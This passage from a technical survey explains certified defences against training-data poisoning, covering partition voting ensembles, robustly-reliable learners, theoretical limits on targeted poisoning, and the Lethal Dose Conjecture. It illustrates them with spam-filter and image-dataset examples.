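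Certified accuracy is stricter than necessary for a claim about expected accuracy alone, because it assumes the adversary can use the whole budget separately on each test example, when in reality the same poisoned training set must be used for all of them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a collective certificate for the voting method, which bounds the share of a group of test examples that stay correct under a single shared budget. If an adversary could overturn either of two votes but would have to corrupt different models for each, ordinary certified accuracy counts both as lost, while the collective certificate may count only one.

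### The price in clean accuracy

With k models, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed against only about k/2 changes to the training set. Larger certificates therefore require more models, which leaves less data for each. To guarantee a prediction against 500 emails added to a training set of 10,000, a developer would need about 1,000 models, each trained on ten emails.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%:

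| Dataset and type of change | Models | Clean accuracy | Changes that half the test images survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, additions or deletions | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST, additions or deletions | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, additions or deletions | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, additions or deletions | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs, additions or deletions | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
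| Traffic signs, additions or deletions | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 50 | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |
| Traffic signs, label flips | 400 | 95.80% | 176 |

On MNIST, with 3,000 models each trained on about 20 images, the average model was right only half the time, but the vote was right on 93% of the test images. Photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10, are harder to learn from so few examples. With 50 models, CIFAR-10 accuracy was about 25 points below the 95% that an ordinary network of a different design reached on the same dataset in the experiments on unlearnable images. For half the test images, the prediction was guaranteed to withstand nine changes to the training set of 50,000 images. Going from 50 models to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the certificates, because the weaker models no longer agreed by wide enough margins.

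The results for label flips are much better because the adversary cannot change the images. All the models can therefore share features learned from the whole set of images without labels, and each model uses only the labels in its own part of the training set to map those features to classes. In the easiest case, separating handwritten ones from sevens, a specialised version had a certified accuracy of 95.5% against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels.

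Later work has strengthened these guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example in several models according to a fixed plan. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues drop the assumption that a single label flip can always change a model's vote. They compute how many flips it would take to change each model's vote, then find the fewest flips that would overturn the ensemble's vote.

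For example, suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 and ties go to the runner-up. The ordinary certificate covers one label flip. If each of the seven models needs at least 30 flips before it changes sides, changing two votes takes at least 60 flips, so the prediction survives 59. On CIFAR-10, the median number of flips withstood was up to 26.5% higher for ten models certified this way than for 1,000 models with the ordinary certificate. The exact version applies to networks of unlimited width, which behave like a simpler model whose response to label flips is easier to calculate. The improvement applies only to label flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe partition voting as the state of the art against general poisoning.

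Partition voting works badly when there is little data to divide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that classify the items in a network partly by their links. On the Cora-ML dataset, splitting the labels among 100 models reduced clean accuracy to just over 20%. The paper's method generally restored it to between 70% and 80% and also raised certified accuracy. But on the smaller datasets, when the adversary could alter both labels and links, splitting the data into more than about ten parts was impractical, and hardly any predictions were certified against even one change.

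### Predictions that are guaranteed to be correct

A voting certificate does not show whether the stable label is correct. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) design learners that give a poisoning budget with each prediction, expressed as a share of the training set. The prediction is guaranteed to be correct if the adversary replaced no more than that share and the class of candidates contains a perfect classifier. This holds even if the adversary knows the test case and aims the whole attack at it.

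To classify a new email, the learner looks at the candidates that call it "spam" and finds the fewest training labels that any of them disagrees with. It does the same for the candidates that call the email "legitimate". The learner predicts the label with the smaller number, and the larger number determines the budget.

Suppose that, among filters that label a new email "spam", the best disagrees with 300 of the 10,000 training examples, and among those that label it "legitimate", the best disagrees with 900. The perfect filter disagrees only with corrupted examples. If the adversary replaced at most 899 examples (8.99% of the training set), the perfect filter therefore cannot label the email "legitimate", so the email must be spam. The 300 disagreements also imply that at least 300 examples are corrupt or that the class contains no perfect filter.

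This guarantee uses disagreements with the training set, but it depends on the gap between two candidates' scores, not on either score alone. If the scores are equal, the learner abstains. An adversary can therefore still cause harm by making the learner abstain or by lowering the budgets, but cannot make it confidently wrong.

The learner has the largest possible region of confidence. Suppose another classifier disagrees with the true one on a new email but on at most a fraction 2η of the clean sample. An adversary with budget η can then make the two classifiers indistinguishable, as in the earlier argument for replacement, so no learner can safely label the email. Balcan and colleagues prove that their learner is confident about every input for which no such classifier exists.

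The size of this region depends on the class and on the source. For linear classifiers with inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, the learner may lack confidence on a share of inputs of up to

π√d · (2η + ξ),

where ξ allows for sampling. With nine dimensions, 1% of the data poisoned and ξ = 0.1%, this is 19.8%, so the learner is confident on at least 80% of inputs. With 100 dimensions, the guarantee drops to 34%.

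Under the assumptions, predictions with a budget of at least η are correct, so a developer can count them without labels to get a lower bound on expected accuracy. If 1,700 of 2,000 emails that arrived after training get a budget of at least η, and the adversary stayed within η, expected accuracy is at least 82.0% with 95% confidence.

The learner always abstains if it uses a neural network that can fit any labels. Some setting of the network fits the entire training set and calls the new email spam, and another fits it equally well and calls the email legitimate, so both numbers are zero. Balcan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for classes that contain no perfect classifier. For these classes, an adversary can cause a confident mistake only where every low-error candidate would have made the same mistake.

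Computing the two numbers can also be hard. For the digit "0", Gupta and colleagues computed the fewest disagreements among candidates that give a test case a certain label, and their result implies that a robustly-reliable learner would have guaranteed its prediction for that digit against at most one corrupted label. They prove that deciding whether this minimum is below a given threshold is NP-complete for linear classifiers, by a reduction from vertex cover, the same problem used to show that ERM is hard for feature lists.

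A lower bound is easier to get and is enough for a safe claim. Gupta and colleagues split the training set into small parts, find the fewest disagreements any classifier can have on each part, and add these minimums up. A single classifier has at least the minimum on every part, so its total cannot be lower than this sum. Balcan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by restricting the problem to linear classifiers and certain smooth, single-peaked distributions of inputs. For these, they give a fast algorithm whose region of confidence under malicious noise is close to the best possible.

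### How well any learner can resist targeted attacks

Gao and colleagues studied when learning is possible under targeted poisoning. If the number of examples the adversary can change grows more slowly than the training set, for instance as its square root, every hypothesis class learnable without poison remains learnable, and the learner can certify its predictions. If the adversary can change a fixed share of the training set, more data does not generally reduce the error to zero, and in some cases the adversary can push the expected error towards 100%.

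Hanneke and colleagues showed that when an adversary can poison a fixed share η of the training data and the class contains a perfect classifier, the best achievable adversarial risk is proportional to dη, where d is the VC dimension. If the adversary must use one attack for all test cases, ERM's guarantee is 2η regardless of d. The example with 20 kinds of mail illustrates the source of the factor d. The class there has a VC dimension of 20, and the adversary can concentrate all the poisoning on the twentieth of the data that matters for the target.

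Their learner also uses voting. It splits the n examples into about 7ηn consecutive parts and trains a model on each, so ηn replacements can affect at most a seventh of the models. With 10,000 emails and η = 1%, there are 700 models trained on about 14 emails each, and the adversary can affect at most 100 of them. If at least 451 models would have been right without the attack, the majority vote stays right. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the best constant multiplying dη, so the theorem does not give a usable percentage for a particular filter.

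Deterministic learners have a further weakness when no candidate is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues prove that an adversary can force every deterministic learner to about twice the error of the best candidate. Suppose a company receives many copies of one ambiguous message, and each copy is spam with probability ½. Even the best filter is wrong half the time. Among 1,000 training copies, the number labelled "spam" will usually be within 32 of 500. An adversary who knows the correct label of the next copy can therefore nearly always make the wrong label the majority by changing about 3% of the labels. A filter that follows the majority is then wrong almost every time.

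Randomisation helps because the learner's probability of predicting "spam" can change gradually with the count, instead of jumping at 500. The learner in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) chooses a candidate at random, with exponentially higher probabilities for those with lower training error. Its adversarial risk exceeds the best candidate's error by about √(dη), which the paper proves is optimal up to logarithmic factors. A learner can achieve the same guarantee even if the adversary sees its random choices before poisoning the data. However, √(dη) can be much larger than dη. With d = 21 and η = 0.1%, and ignoring constants, √(dη) is 14.5% and dη is 2.1%.

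### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These results concern the worst source for a given class, whereas *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for each task and test case. It conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict the case accurately, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The reasoning is that if N/n examples are poisoned, a random selection of n examples contains one poisoned example on average.

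For instance, if a good filter needs 200 clean emails, a training set of 10,000 should withstand on the order of 50 changes. Partition voting comes close to this limit, since a unanimous vote among 50 models trained on 200 emails each withstands about 25 changes. If the conjecture is true, voting is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, and a stronger defence requires a learner that needs less data.

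Wang, Levine and Feizi prove the predicted scaling in simple settings. In one, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match k groups to k labels. This takes on the order of k examples, and an adversary can defeat any learner by poisoning about 1/k of the training set. In another, the learner has to memorise unrelated labels for m inputs, and the same relation holds with m in place of k.

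Their experiments tested the practical advice by using stronger data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image. The individual models reached the same accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on traffic signs, so the developer could use more models without losing accuracy. The vote then withstood roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs. This supports the claim that data efficiency improves voting, but it is weak evidence for the conjectured limit, because a different defence might still do better than voting.

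The limit looks doubtful when the labels are uncertain. Suppose 51% of the copies of a message are spam. Identifying the more common label with 95% confidence takes about 6,800 copies, so with 100,000 copies the conjecture suggests a tolerance of about 15 changes, up to a constant. But in a simple count of all 100,000 labels, "spam" leads by about 2,000, and an adversary would have to add about that many copies to overturn the result. The discrepancy grows as the share of spam approaches 50%, so no single constant accounts for it in all such cases.

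A limit for one test case also does not translate directly into a limit for expected accuracy. Wang, Levine and Feizi suggest averaging the tolerable doses over all test cases. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that averaging treats each case as if it had its own poisoned examples, whereas an attack on overall accuracy has to damage many predictions with the same set.
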